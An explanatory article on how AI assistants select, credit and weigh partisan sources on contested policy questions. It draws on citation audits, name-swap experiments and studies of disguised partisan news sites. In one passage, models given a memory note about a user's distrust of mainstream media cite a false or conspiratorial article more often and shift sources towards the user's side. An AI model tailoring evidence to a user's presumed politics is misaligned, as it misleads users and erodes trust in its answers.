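# How AI assistants should represent partisan sources on contested policy questions

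## What is a partisan source, and what does an assistant do with it?

An AI assistant is a conversational system, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, that answers questions in ordinary prose, often after searching the web. Many of the political questions people ask it are contested policy questions, which ask what a government should do and on which informed people disagree. Examples are whether a state should cap rent increases and whether a country should build more nuclear plants. Much of the writing on these questions comes from people who want a particular answer, and an assistant that searches for material will find their writing.

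A partisan source is one that works for, or consistently favours, a party, an ideology or a cause. A source can be partisan whether or not its claims are true. A partisan source is also an advocacy source if its stated purpose is to win a policy outcome. Examples include campaign groups, trade associations and unions.

A small but growing minority of people in the United States get news from AI assistants. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, in which 15% of adults said they do so at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 65% never do, and 1% prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. Far more people see AI-written answers without asking for them, in the summaries that search engines now show alongside their links. In the same survey, 59% of adults said they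 see these summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025, although Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, adds that people may partly just be noticing them more. Search engines are still a much more common way to get news than chatbots, and seven in ten adults use them for it at least sometimes (Reed, 2026, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*). Explicitly political use of chatbots is rarer. About half of US adults use chatbots for something, but in October 2026 only 8% had used one for information about the midterm elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

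The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) also reports growth internationally, with weekly use for news rising from 7% to 10% across the countries it surveys. The trade publication Press Gazette points out that the same data show no rise in the UK or the US, which seems to conflict with Pew's US figures. But the two surveys asked different questions, and one about the past week could miss growth among occasional users that Pew's question would pick up.

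The Reuters Institute also found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a source is. Across 27 countries, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and only 4% said they always or often click through to the original story. So fewer than half of the users report regularly looking at the source. The rest will probably learn only what the assistant tells them about it. Chatbot use for news is also higher among people who place themselves very far left (16%) or very far right (15%).

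### The kinds of source

A search on almost any policy question turns up a mixture of the following.

| Kind of source | Examples | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Official nonpartisan bodies | US Congressional Budget Office, UK Office for Budget Responsibility | A legislature or government, under rules meant to keep it out of party politics |
| Academic work | Journal articles, working papers | Other researchers, sometimes a funder |
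| General news | Associated Press, BBC | Editors and a broad audience |
| Partisan outlets | *National Review* (conservative), *Jacobin* (socialist) | Readers who mostly share the outlet's politics |
| Think tanks | Heritage Foundation (conservative), Center for American Progress (progressive), Brookings Institution (calls itself nonpartisan) | Donors and a board |
| Advocacy groups | Sierra Club, National Rifle Association, US Chamber of Commerce | Members and donors who want a policy outcome |
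| Party and campaign sites | Party platforms, candidates' issue pages | The party or candidate |

The table makes these categories look more distinct than they are. Think tanks range from near-academic institutes to near-equivalents of a party's research department. A government ministry may have both statisticians who work under strict independence rules and a press office that defends the minister. Newspapers publish reporting and opinion columns under the same name, and a professor can publish in a good journal while taking consulting fees from the industry under study. Some political operations also run sites that imitate local newspapers, so a page from the bottom of the table looks like one from the middle.

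### Bias, reliability and independence

When people call a source "partisan" as a criticism, they usually have one of three complaints in mind, and the complaints come apart.

A source is biased if it favours a side. A magazine that has run forty articles in favour of rent caps and none against is biased on rent caps. A source is reliable if its facts are right. If the magazine prints last year's median rent and the figure matches the official one, it is reliable on that point. A source is independent if it has no stake in the outcome. A landlords' association has a stake because a cap would cost its members money, but the magazine may have no stake beyond its convictions.

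A source can be biased and still accurate. A tenants' union obviously takes a side and has a stake in housing policy, but if it copies its rent figures correctly from the census, they are as reliable as the census. An unbiased source can also be wrong, as when a hurried reporter with no view on housing and nothing to gain misreads a table and prints a number that is off by a factor of ten.

Reliability also varies from claim to claim. A party's website is the best place to learn what that party proposes, but a poor place to learn whether the other party's plan would work. A source can also mislead by what it leaves out, even if everything it prints is true. The tenants' union may correctly report every rent increase in the city and never mention how few homes builders started that year. Checking each sentence for errors wouldn't reveal the omission, so a reader would need to know that the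 union has a side in order to look for what is missing.

### Factual claims and value judgements

Whether a state should limit rent increases to 5% a year is partly a factual question. Evidence bears on whether sitting tenants would pay less, how many fewer homes developers would build, if any, and whether some landlords would sell, even where that evidence is thin or the studies disagree. The answer also depends on how much the security of current renters should count against the prospects of people who will be looking for a home in ten years, and on how far the state may go in telling owners what to charge. No study can settle those two issues, so economists who agree on every estimate can still vote differently.

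A partisan source has different uses for factual and value questions. When a claim is factual, the landlords' association is one source among several, and its record and methods matter. The association is also a good authority on what landlords want and why they think it just, and a rating of its accuracy is irrelevant to that value question.

In practice the two parts often mix. Words like "fair" and "affordable" contain both, and the choice of which facts to ask about reflects a view of what matters. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) give a pair of queries about a nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office report on the minimum wage. The left-leaning query asks about people lifted out of poverty, and the right-leaning one asks about jobs lost. The report gives both figures, so an assistant that answered either query accurately and stopped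 there would leave its user with only one of them.

### From question to answer

During the 2026 US midterm campaign, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, took the 35 Senate races one by one and put an identical, simple question about each to five AI models. They repeated this daily for 18 days and recorded more than 15,750 answers. In the process they describe, which takes seconds, the model starts with its existing knowledge of the subject, writes web searches to fill the gaps, gets back a list of pages, reads some of them, and cites a handful. Documentation from the companies that build these tools describes much the same process. Amazon adds that its version can rewrite a query based on what it has found and search again before answering.

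Information about a source can be lost at every stage, even before the assistant finds any pages. The assistant rarely searches for the user's exact words. In Google's method, called "query fan-out", the model generates several related searches and runs them together. Google gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, which leads to searches for the best herbicides, for removing weeds without chemicals and for preventing weeds. The first two searches reflect competing approaches to weed control. The searches also differ a good deal by product. In the Senate study, Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and concentrated on positions.

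The wording of a search matters as well as its subject. Tang and colleagues tested six retrievers, the components that match a query to documents. Five of them were of the now standard kind, which turns the query and every document into long lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers lie closest to the query's. The sixth matched on shared words. The test archive held about 17,000 news articles, drawn from stories for which it had equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning pieces. A language model then wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, each pair on the same story and from the same angle, with one query phrased as a left-leaning person might put it and the other as a right-leaning person might. For each query the researchers computed

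lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) ÷ number of articles retrieved,

which runs from −1, when every article leans left, to +1, when every article leans right. A retriever indifferent to the asker's politics would score both halves of a pair alike. None of the six did; each shifted towards the asker's own side. The same thing happened with real questions from two political forums on Reddit. The experiment fed its queries straight to the retriever, whereas an assistant usually rewrites the user's question first. That rewriting could strip the slant out or pass it along, so the result shows a pressure on the search step and leaves open how much of it reaches a finished answer.

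Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for Claude's search function, lists four fields for each search result: the web address, the title, the date of the site's last update and the page's content. Amazon lists a title, an address and a snippet. Neither list includes who owns the site, who pays for it or which side it takes, so the model has to work that out from the address, the page or memory. It can identify the Heritage Foundation from memory, but if some property companies set up a "Coalition for Housing Choice" last spring (an invented example), it may have only the name to go on.

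The assistant then chooses what to read, though the business that builds a product on the model may have already restricted searches to approved sites or blocked others. OpenAI allows lists of up to 100 sites for either purpose. Its reasoning models can open a page from the remaining sites and search it for particular words, which helps them find a statistic in a long report but makes it easy to miss the funding note on the last page. Anthropic describes a newer option in which Claude writes a small program to filter the results so that only content relevant to the request reaches the model. The program could easily filter out a line saying who publishes the page.

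Choosing sources well takes more than finding a relevant passage. *From Search to Decision* (2026), a review of how language models learn to seek information, separates three judgements: whether a passage supports the claim, whether there is enough evidence overall, and whether the source deserves trust. A model can do well on the first without addressing the third, because a passage can fully support a claim and still be wrong. There is some evidence that models respond to who is speaking. In the experiments in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), every model tested preferred information with a named source to conflicting information without one. This preference is generally sensible, but any advocacy group can put a name on a claim.

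Condensing a source probably does the most damage. Suppose a landlords' association reports that the members it surveyed expect to build a third fewer homes under a cap. When the assistant condenses several pages of the report into a paragraph, this becomes "a cap would reduce construction by a third". The new sentence omits the association, the survey and the fact that this was a prediction by people with money at stake, yet nothing in it looks wrong. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise chatbot answers, describes the underlying difficulty, which is that the boundary between source and summary blurs when the same assistant produces a claim, names the authority for it and describes the evidence.

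Last, the assistant attaches citations, which are links or references that show where a statement came from but give no information about the source itself. Claude's citations consist of an address, a title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. OpenAI's tool links only the most relevant pages in its answer, and the model often consults more pages than that, so a page can shape an answer without appearing in it. If a developer turns off inline citations in xAI's tool, which runs on Grok, the answer has only a list of sources that are not matched to particular sentences. Audits have also repeatedly found citations that do not support the claim beside them.

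### Answers without a search

All of this applies only when the assistant searches, and often it doesn't. According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when stable knowledge is enough. It would search to answer a question about last week's housing bill, but it might well not search for the main arguments for and against rent control, since those are decades old.

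The answer then comes from training. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes generative AI as learning patterns and structures from data and using them to create something new. The model keeps the patterns but no list of references. If a think tank's estimate appeared in its own report, in three hundred news stories and in a thousand forum posts, the model may reproduce the number with no record of where it started. If asked for a source, it can offer a likely one, which may be right, but it is guessing rather than looking anything up. Researchers can search the training text for matching passages if the developer has published it. Users of the big commercial assistants can't do that, and even a match would not prove that the model learned the claim there.

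### Three decisions

Whether or not it searches, an assistant that draws on partisan material makes three choices, by design or by default. Crediting is the choice between saying in the sentence itself whose claim it is, which is called in-text attribution, and stating the claim as plain fact with at most a link after it. Describing is the choice of words, if any, that tell the reader who the source is and what it stands to gain. Weighting is the choice of how much room each side gets. In the rent example, the assistant has to decide whether to name the landlords' association, whether to mention that its members own the buildings, and how many sentences to give its survey compared with the tenants' union and any independent research.

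## Which sources do assistants cite on political questions, and why those?

Researchers can study which sources assistants cite by collecting thousands of answers, extracting the links and classifying the sites they lead to. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, and most of those that measured political leaning found that assistants cite a mix of news outlets that is left of centre on American scales. They have made less progress in explaining why. Most of them also give too little argument for concluding from a left-leaning mix that an assistant is biased.

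### Counting the links

Yang's *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) uses data from AI Search Arena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two AI search systems side by side and pick the better one. Between March and May 2025, the site collected about 24,000 conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Of the 366,087 citations in the answers, only 9% were to news outlets, and Yang's findings about political leaning apply only to those.

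A leaning score places an outlet on a left–right scale. Some organisations score outlets by asking people to rate them, but Yang used scores based on who shares each outlet's links. Researchers had matched more than 1.5 million Twitter users to their US voter registration records, so they could see who shared links to which site. An outlet shared almost exclusively by Democrats scores near −1, and one shared almost exclusively by Republicans scores near +1. Yang called outlets below −0.33 left-leaning, those above +0.33 right-leaning and the rest centre. To measure quality, Yang used a score that combines the judgements of several rating organisations and fact-checkers, and counted outlets above the midpoint as high quality.

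| Provider | Left-leaning share of news citations | Right-leaning share | High-quality share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |

Most citations went to outlets classed as centrist, about three-quarters of them for Google and Perplexity and 85% for OpenAI. Right-leaning outlets received a tiny share from every provider. The cut-offs define the centre broadly enough to include the *New York Times*, CNN and the *Guardian*, so readers who consider those outlets liberal will find the left-leaning share much too small. Much of OpenAI's centrist share comes from two news agencies, Reuters (22.8% of its news citations) and the Associated Press (12.2%).

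Yang tested which differences between two answers predicted the user's choice, using the 1,534 contests on the site in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. Longer answers won more often, but the political leaning and quality of the cited outlets made no detectable difference. A company that tunes its product to users' choices would therefore get little pressure from them to change the mix of sources in either direction. However, the data contained so few right-leaning citations that the test was unlikely to show how people react to them.

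Most of the questions were also about nonpolitical subjects, including technology, sport and entertainment. Yang found no significant evidence that questions about the news drew more left-leaning citations than the rest. Yang concludes that the pattern comes mainly from the systems rather than from what people ask them.

The leftward lean in cited sources may also predate language models. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 55,936 queries to six AI products (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode) and to ordinary Google and Bing. The queries came from terms trending in the United States in July and August 2025, related questions suggested by Google, and 2,281 controversial questions on Quora. They measured the sources' political leaning with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact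 Check, which in this study run from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The average rating was left of zero for all eight engines, including ordinary Google and Bing.

The AI products cited a different mix of sites from the search engines. They gave an average of 4.3 links per answer, against 10.3 on a first page of ordinary search results, and 37% of all the domains in the study appeared only in AI answers. When an AI product cited a site that Google or Bing also listed, it was most often their top result.

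Some of this study's product comparisons deserve less weight than the overall direction. Zhang and colleagues call Grok the least neutral product because only 16% of its responses averaged exactly zero. A response that cites a single outlet slightly off centre fails that test, and 82% of Grok's responses cited no website. About half of the ratings were also categories without numbers, so the researchers used each category's average.

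### What leaning scores miss

Leaning scores exist mostly for news outlets, so they are of little use for assessing companies, trade bodies and campaigns, which are often the sources with the most at stake in a policy. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), who work with Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, sorted sources by type instead. They put 3,135 questions to the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok current in May 2026. An AI judge classified each cited source as primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal, and separately flagged media under state control. Claude had the highest average source-quality score, 81.5 out of 100, and Grok had the lowest, 73.7.

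Forum AI's own account, *Introducing NewsBench*, reports that more than 45% of responses cited at least one commercial source, such as a retailer, an investment bank or a consulting firm. For Grok, 74% did. On a question about liberals' views of gun regulation, both Claude and Grok cited Ammo.com, an online firearm retailer with a political blog. About 15% of responses cited a state-controlled foreign outlet, rising to 35% on foreign policy questions. Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has.

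These figures depend on how Forum AI drew its categories. Its human experts agreed closely on source types (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and somewhat less on state control (0.69). The state-controlled group includes Al Jazeera, which is left-leaning and high quality in Yang's data, but not the BBC or NPR, which Forum AI counted as editorially independent. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data, and the other three companies did not comment.

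AI assistants differ widely in the sources they cite on elections. In the 15,750 answers about the 2026 Senate races that Miyazaki and Thompson collected, around a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either. More than half of its citations were to news, and it also cited Wikipedia and polls. The outlet cited most was the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls. Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day. States United's *AI and Elections* also found that AI platforms were inconsistent about sending voters to official state websites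 in tests from late 2025 and early 2026.

GPT often cites campaign sites, which are about as partisan as a source can be. That isn't obviously a fault, since a campaign site is the best authority on its own candidate's promises, but a count of links can't show whether GPT also relied on these sites for claims about the opponent. The outlets an assistant cites are also a poor guide to the slant of its answers. When Grok's answers failed Forum AI's neutrality test, they mostly leaned right, yet the outlet it cited most for the Senate races was the *New York Times*.

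### An Icelandic exception that disappeared

In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) found a rightward tilt when they tested a University of Iceland service that uses Google's Gemini models to answer questions about the European Union. Iceland was preparing for an August 2026 referendum on whether to resume talks about joining. The team generated 287 questions by machine and had the system answer each one from the open web, with instructions to prefer authoritative sources and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

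The study measured political leaning using a national survey of who reads what. An outlet's score is the share of its audience on the right minus the share on the left. The Icelandic outlets that the system cited averaged +0.17, compared with a score near zero for the whole population. RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source, never appeared in 287 answers. Five social science students with a background in EU affairs also checked the sources. They objected to at least one source in 35% of the web-based answers they reviewed (65 of 187), usually because they considered it untrustworthy.

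A second run in the same paper undercuts the result about leaning. The researchers gave the same model the same questions and search tool, with a nearly identical prompt, a few days apart from the main run. This time the average was −0.01, and RÚV received 50 citations. The only other known difference was that the model had to return its citations in a fixed format instead of listing references at the end of its answer.

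The first result was already weak, since it rested on 153 references to nine outlets. But the reversal matters for every audit, because most of them observed each product in one configuration over a few weeks. A precise percentage for one product could easily reflect only that configuration or period. The leftward tilt is unlikely to, because several teams found it with different products, questions and scales.

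### What the search tool supplies

A model can cite only the pages that its search tool returns and that publishers let it read. Claude searches with Brave, Gemini with Google's own index, and OpenAI has used a mix of Bing and Google, according to *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD). Most large Western outlets also put articles behind paywalls or block AI companies' crawlers, while state media leave theirs open. FDD thinks this is why assistants send so many readers to state media. FDD is a Washington think tank that argues for a hard line against China and Iran, so it has a stake in the alarm about state media, but its explanation is plausible. The same mechanism should help any partisan site that is free to read, including those that pose as local newspapers.

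Access can't be the whole explanation, though, because the outlet Grok cites most has a paywall. Paywalls also wouldn't obviously shift citations to the left, since several newspapers that raters place left of centre have them.

Fixing the search results makes it easier to isolate what the model itself contributes. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, did this with six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic and five questions about the 2026 midterm elections. For each question, every model saw the same ten articles in shuffled order: three from left-leaning outlets, three from centrist outlets, three from right-leaning outlets, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar then took the first three articles each answer cited, subtracted the number of left-leaning ones from the number of right-leaning ones, and divided by the number cited.

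All six models' citations leaned left, with scores from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. In an answer that cites three articles, a score of −0.33 means one more article from the left than from the right. So the models still cite the left more when the supply of articles is balanced, but the imbalance is far smaller than in Yang's data.

To assemble the articles, Hagar started with pages that real assistants had cited in September 2026. For three of the five questions, those pages included too few right-leaning articles to fill the quota, so Hagar had to search for more. This suggests that much of the imbalance arises before the model makes its final choice, either because fewer such articles exist or because search tools return fewer of them. An obvious weakness of the experiment is that it used only about fifteen right-leaning articles. If those happened to be less relevant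 or less informative than the others, a model with no political bias would have cited them less.

Hagar mainly studied memory, the notes an assistant keeps about its user. A one-line note that the user likes a certain publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user is a Republican moved the balance 0.125 to the right. The matching note about a Democrat moved it 0.035 to the left, which could be chance. A note that the user distrusts mainstream media and is working on a theory about election integrity moved the balance about as far right as the Republican note did.

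The distrust note also made the models cite the false or conspiratorial article more often, by 6.3 percentage points on average. Most of the increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited it in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while the OpenAI models never cited it. Two people who ask the same question may get different sources because of something they said weeks earlier.

### Swapping the names

If a model is given a balanced set of articles and still favours left-leaning outlets, the cause may be how the articles are written or which outlets published them. Ordinary data can't separate these explanations, since every article in *National Review* has both *National Review*'s prose and its name. An experimenter can separate them by moving the name to a different text and checking whether the model's choice follows the name or stays with the text.

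Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, built 1,340 pairs of news articles from 2024. Each pair covered the same event, with one article from an outlet on the left and one from an outlet on the right, according to AllSides, a company that rates the leaning of US media. Human checkers looked at 50 pairs and found the two articles equally relevant to the question in 94% of them. The researchers then gave each pair to five models, asked for an answer with citations, and computed

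index = (left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations) × 100.

A score of zero means even treatment, and a positive score means a lean to the left. All five models leaned left, with scores from 5.0 for a small Qwen model to 10.6 for a larger one. GPT-4o scored 9.2, or about 55 citations of left-leaning sources for every 45 of right-leaning ones.

Next they removed the outlets' names, and in a third version they swapped them, so that the left-leaning article carried the right-leaning outlet's name and vice versa. If the names add an amount *s* to the index and the texts add an amount *c*, the original pairs score *c* + *s* and the pairs without names score *c*. The pairs with swapped names score *c* − *s*, because each name now helps the other side's text. The index should then fall by *s* when the names are removed and by another *s* when they are swapped.

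That is close to what happened. Removing the outlets' names cut the index sharply but left a small lean to the left. Swapping them lowered it by about as much again, nearly reversing the preference, so *s* is large and *c* is small. This is possible because, in a further test, GPT-4o could tell an article's side from its text only 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, but could tell it from the outlet's name alone 99.8% of the time.

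Six conventional retrievers, of the kinds Tang and colleagues tested with slanted queries, scored within about three points of zero on the same pairs when the queries were neutral. Ordinary Google and Bing still lean left in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so their lean presumably comes from what is available on the web and from signals such as links and popularity, rather than from matching words.

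A split of 55 to 45 is far less lopsided than the ratios in Yang's data, where left-leaning citations outnumber right-leaning ones by about 20 to 1 for Perplexity and nearly 50 to 1 for OpenAI. The comparison is rough because the two studies define left and right differently, and because a model that sees only two articles will often cite both, which pulls the index towards zero. Even so, a preference for certain names seems to explain a modest part of the overall tilt, and Hagar's results with balanced pools also suggest this.

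Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, went further by showing 12 models two versions of a story with the same meaning under different outlets' names and asking which had the higher journalistic standards. Larger models had strong preferences, which were similar across companies, while small models had weak ones.

The researchers then asked the models to choose among three real articles, one each from the left, the centre and the right, on each of 3,855 events. Most models favoured outlets on the left and in the centre. When the researchers put those outlets' names on right-leaning articles, the models picked those articles. Some of the skew against right-leaning articles remained when no outlet names appeared, which fits the small value of *c* in the earlier experiment.

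*Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested the effect of a text's stated author rather than its outlet. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts on contested subjects. When the texts had no stated author, the models' ratings agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. When the researchers attributed the same texts to a Chinese person, all four models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave them lower agreement ratings. This is harder to defend than a preference among newspapers, which can be based on each outlet's record of accuracy.

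Telling a model not to skew its citations doesn't work well. Dai and colleagues found that an instruction to keep the answer and its citations unbiased increased the leftward lean in nearly all cases. Khan and colleagues also found that such an instruction had little effect and sometimes made the skew worse. In Iceland, listing trusted sites in the prompt raised their share of citations from 12% to only 21%. More specific requests may work better, since Khan and colleagues had some success telling shopping assistants to favour price or delivery speed.

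### When a preference for a name is reasonable

Swapping outlets' names shows that the name caused the choice, but not that the choice was wrong. A reader who can't check a story is right to trust an outlet more if it has usually been accurate. The models in the first experiment by Khan and colleagues were answering a question about journalistic standards, and an outlet's name is good evidence of those.

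Some of the preferences Dai and colleagues found do look like judgements of expertise. When models chose readings for a seminar, they picked papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the subject was medicine and 19% of the time if it was computer vision. A model that ignored names couldn't make this distinction. Dai and colleagues point out that hiding names from assistants would also make it easier for unreliable sites to get cited.

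Other preferences are hard to justify. Some models favoured sources with more followers, others those with fewer. Models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether it was given in years or as a founding date. One small model chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but only 53% of the time, close to chance, when it was identified by its X handle. An impostor could exploit this sensitivity to how a source is presented.

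Khan and colleagues don't know where the preferences come from. They tested whether models favour outlets whose names often appear near the phrase "journalistic standards" in training text, but this didn't explain the rankings. Fox News appeared near the phrase often and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. Later training seems to matter, because two models built on the same base had markedly different preferences. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are good or bad. That depends on whether the favoured outlets are more accurate, which their data can't show.

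### Tilted compared with what?

The same set of citations can be proportionate by one measure and lean left by another. Suppose an assistant answers questions about rent caps with 30 citations to left-leaning outlets and 10 to right-leaning ones. If left-leaning outlets published three-quarters of the articles on the subject, the citations match the supply. They would still lean further left than the audience if the public reads the two groups equally, and further left than the electorate if voters are evenly split. And if left-leaning outlets published three times as many accurate articles, a more even mix would have meant citing less accurate ones.

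The audits use different baselines, often with little explanation. Hagar compares citations with the supply of sources, which the experiment fixes. Einarsson and colleagues compare the readers of the cited outlets with the whole population. Yang uses the zero point of a scale, which means that Democrats and Republicans share an outlet equally. Zhang and colleagues also use a zero point, but theirs is a rating website's idea of the American centre.

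The right baseline depends on the question. For a factual claim, such as how many homes a city built last year, the right baseline is accuracy, and it does no harm if every good source happens to lean the same way. For a question about what a city's residents want from housing policy, accuracy ratings help very little, and a mix of sources that omits the views of half the electorate gives an incomplete answer. The supply of available sources is the fairest baseline for testing the assistant itself, but it doesn't correct for whatever determines who writes about politics and who can afford to publish for free.

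### Reliability, or slanted ratings?

Defenders of the current mix can point out that around nine in ten of the news citations in Yang's data went to outlets that raters consider high quality. They can argue that the political tilt is a side effect of selecting for quality, which everyone wants. If raters also score right-leaning outlets lower on average, a system that selects only for quality will cite fewer of them.

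The argument that assistants cite left-leaning outlets more because those outlets are more reliable is a serious one, but the audits don't test it properly. A proper test would compare outlets with equal quality scores and check whether left-leaning ones still get more citations. Yang reports leaning and quality separately and doesn't make this comparison. Research on Wikipedia, which accounted for nearly a third of the appearances by rated sites in the study by Zhang and colleagues, does control for reliability. Dolan (2025), in *Wikipedia's news sources show a moderate liberal leaning*, describes research that found this leaning even after accounting for the sources' factual reliability. That makes it less likely that reliability explains all of the tilt in assistants, though it's evidence about Wikipedia's editors, not language models.

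Citing a good outlet doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In the tests by Wilde and colleagues, Claude had the best source scores, but 41% of its responses contained at least one false claim, compared with 9% for ChatGPT, which had weaker sources.

One objection to the ratings is that people made them, and people disagree. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) compared AllSides with Ad Fontes Media, another company that rates news outlets, and found that they placed the *Daily Signal*, Newsmax and Mic on opposite sides of the centre. Disagreement about well-known outlets matters more. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) gave models a list of ten outlets to draw on. Claude strayed from the list 62.5% of the time and ChatGPT 24.9%. When they kept to it, they mostly cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN, which the paper counts as a preference for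 the left. In Yang's data the *New York Times* and CNN are in the centre, so under those ratings the same citations would have leaned left much less.

Despite these disputes, the scales largely agree. The audience scores that Yang used closely match AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check, although they are based on who shares an outlet's links rather than on anyone's opinion of it. This is good evidence that the leaning scores measure something real, even if the choice of cutoff is arbitrary. Reliability ratings have no comparable check, because they all rest on somebody's judgement of what counts as accurate and responsible reporting. Combining several sets of ratings removes the quirks of each one but not a slant they share.

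Models have probably absorbed the same judgements from their training text, so it proves little when a model and a rating organisation agree about an outlet. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023), researchers had nine models rate more than 7,000 news sites. The models' ratings agreed closely with one another but only moderately with those of human experts, and by default the models favoured liberal outlets. So the models don't simply use the experts' measure of credibility, and the difference favours liberal outlets, as the citations do.

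### An older attempt to read slant from citations

In *A Measure of Media Bias*, Groseclose and Milyo (2005) tried to measure the slant of US news outlets from the think tanks and policy groups they cited. They first counted how often each member of Congress cited each of about 200 such groups in speeches. Members already had scores from 0 to 100 from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal organisation that grades their votes. Groseclose and Milyo used the counts and scores to fit a model in which the chance that a member with score *x* cites group *j* is proportional to exp(*a* + *bx*). For each group, *a* measures how often everyone cites it and *b* measures how much more liberals cite it than conservatives. They then counted each outlet's citations of the same groups and solved for the score of an imaginary member of Congress who would cite them in the same proportions.

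Eighteen of the 20 outlets in the study scored to the left of the average member of Congress. The exceptions were the *Washington Times* and a Fox News programme. The news pages of the *Wall Street Journal* had the most liberal score, which surprised people who knew the paper from its conservative editorials.

The main criticism is that the method assumes reporters and politicians cite groups for the same reason. A politician usually quotes a group that agrees with them. A reporter may quote one because it has the best data, because it is easy to reach, or because the story needs someone from each side. If liberals in Congress like to quote a respected research institute, a reporter who relies on it for its expertise gets a liberal score. The method can also misplace the groups themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union, which most Americans would place well to the left, scored near the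 centre, partly because the Republican senator Mitch McConnell kept quoting it against limits on campaign spending.

The same objection applies even more strongly to counts of assistants' links, because researchers can't rely on a model's explanation of why it cited a page. An assistant may link to a trade association to adopt its forecast, to explain why economists doubt that forecast or to report what the association's members want, and a count doesn't distinguish between these uses. To find out whether the tilt reflects accuracy, researchers would have to check the individual claims that assistants take from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, using checkers who can't see where each claim came from, and none of these audits did that.

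## How do partisan sites posing as news get into answers?

Only outlets that somebody has rated have a leaning score, and some of the most partisan sites that assistants cite are too new or obscure to have been rated. A disguised partisan site looks like an independent news outlet, usually a local one, but its operators run it to promote a party or a candidate. Journalists often call these sites "pink slime", after a cheap filler in minced beef.

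Partisan sites posing as news date from before 2016 but have become very easy to set up, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Interlochen Public Radio (2026). NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, counted 1,265 of them in the United States in *Sad Milestone* (2024), more than the number of daily local newspapers. Its count includes some sites with ties to foreign governments. Both progressive and conservative funders pay for these sites, according to *Pink Slime*, from Columbia University's Tow Center. But most of the sites it identified belonged to one network, Metric Media, which had links to conservative and pro-business groups.

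In 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and found that they treated Russian sites posing as American local newspapers as real ones, even in response to neutral questions. In the autumn of 2026, three investigations examined the sources chatbots cited on the US midterm elections.

### The NewsGuard audit

NewsGuard's analysts published the largest of the three in *Politico* on 25 September. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), they gave seven chatbots election prompts involving twelve disguised sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, and collected 168 answers. Of these, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer called a cited site partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in its text, even if other links came afterwards.

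| Chatbot | Share of answers citing a disguised site | Equivalent number out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 17 |
| Copilot | 54.2% | 13 |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | 13 |
| Claude | 50.0% | 12 |
| Gemini | 41.7% | 10 |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | 9 |
| Grok | 29.2% | 7 |

The right-hand column assumes that each chatbot gave 24 answers, which fits every percentage. With so few answers per chatbot, the order of the five in the middle means little, since only four answers separate them. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is more likely to be real, but Grok may cite fewer bad sites because it cites fewer sites overall. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that most of Grok's responses cited no website.

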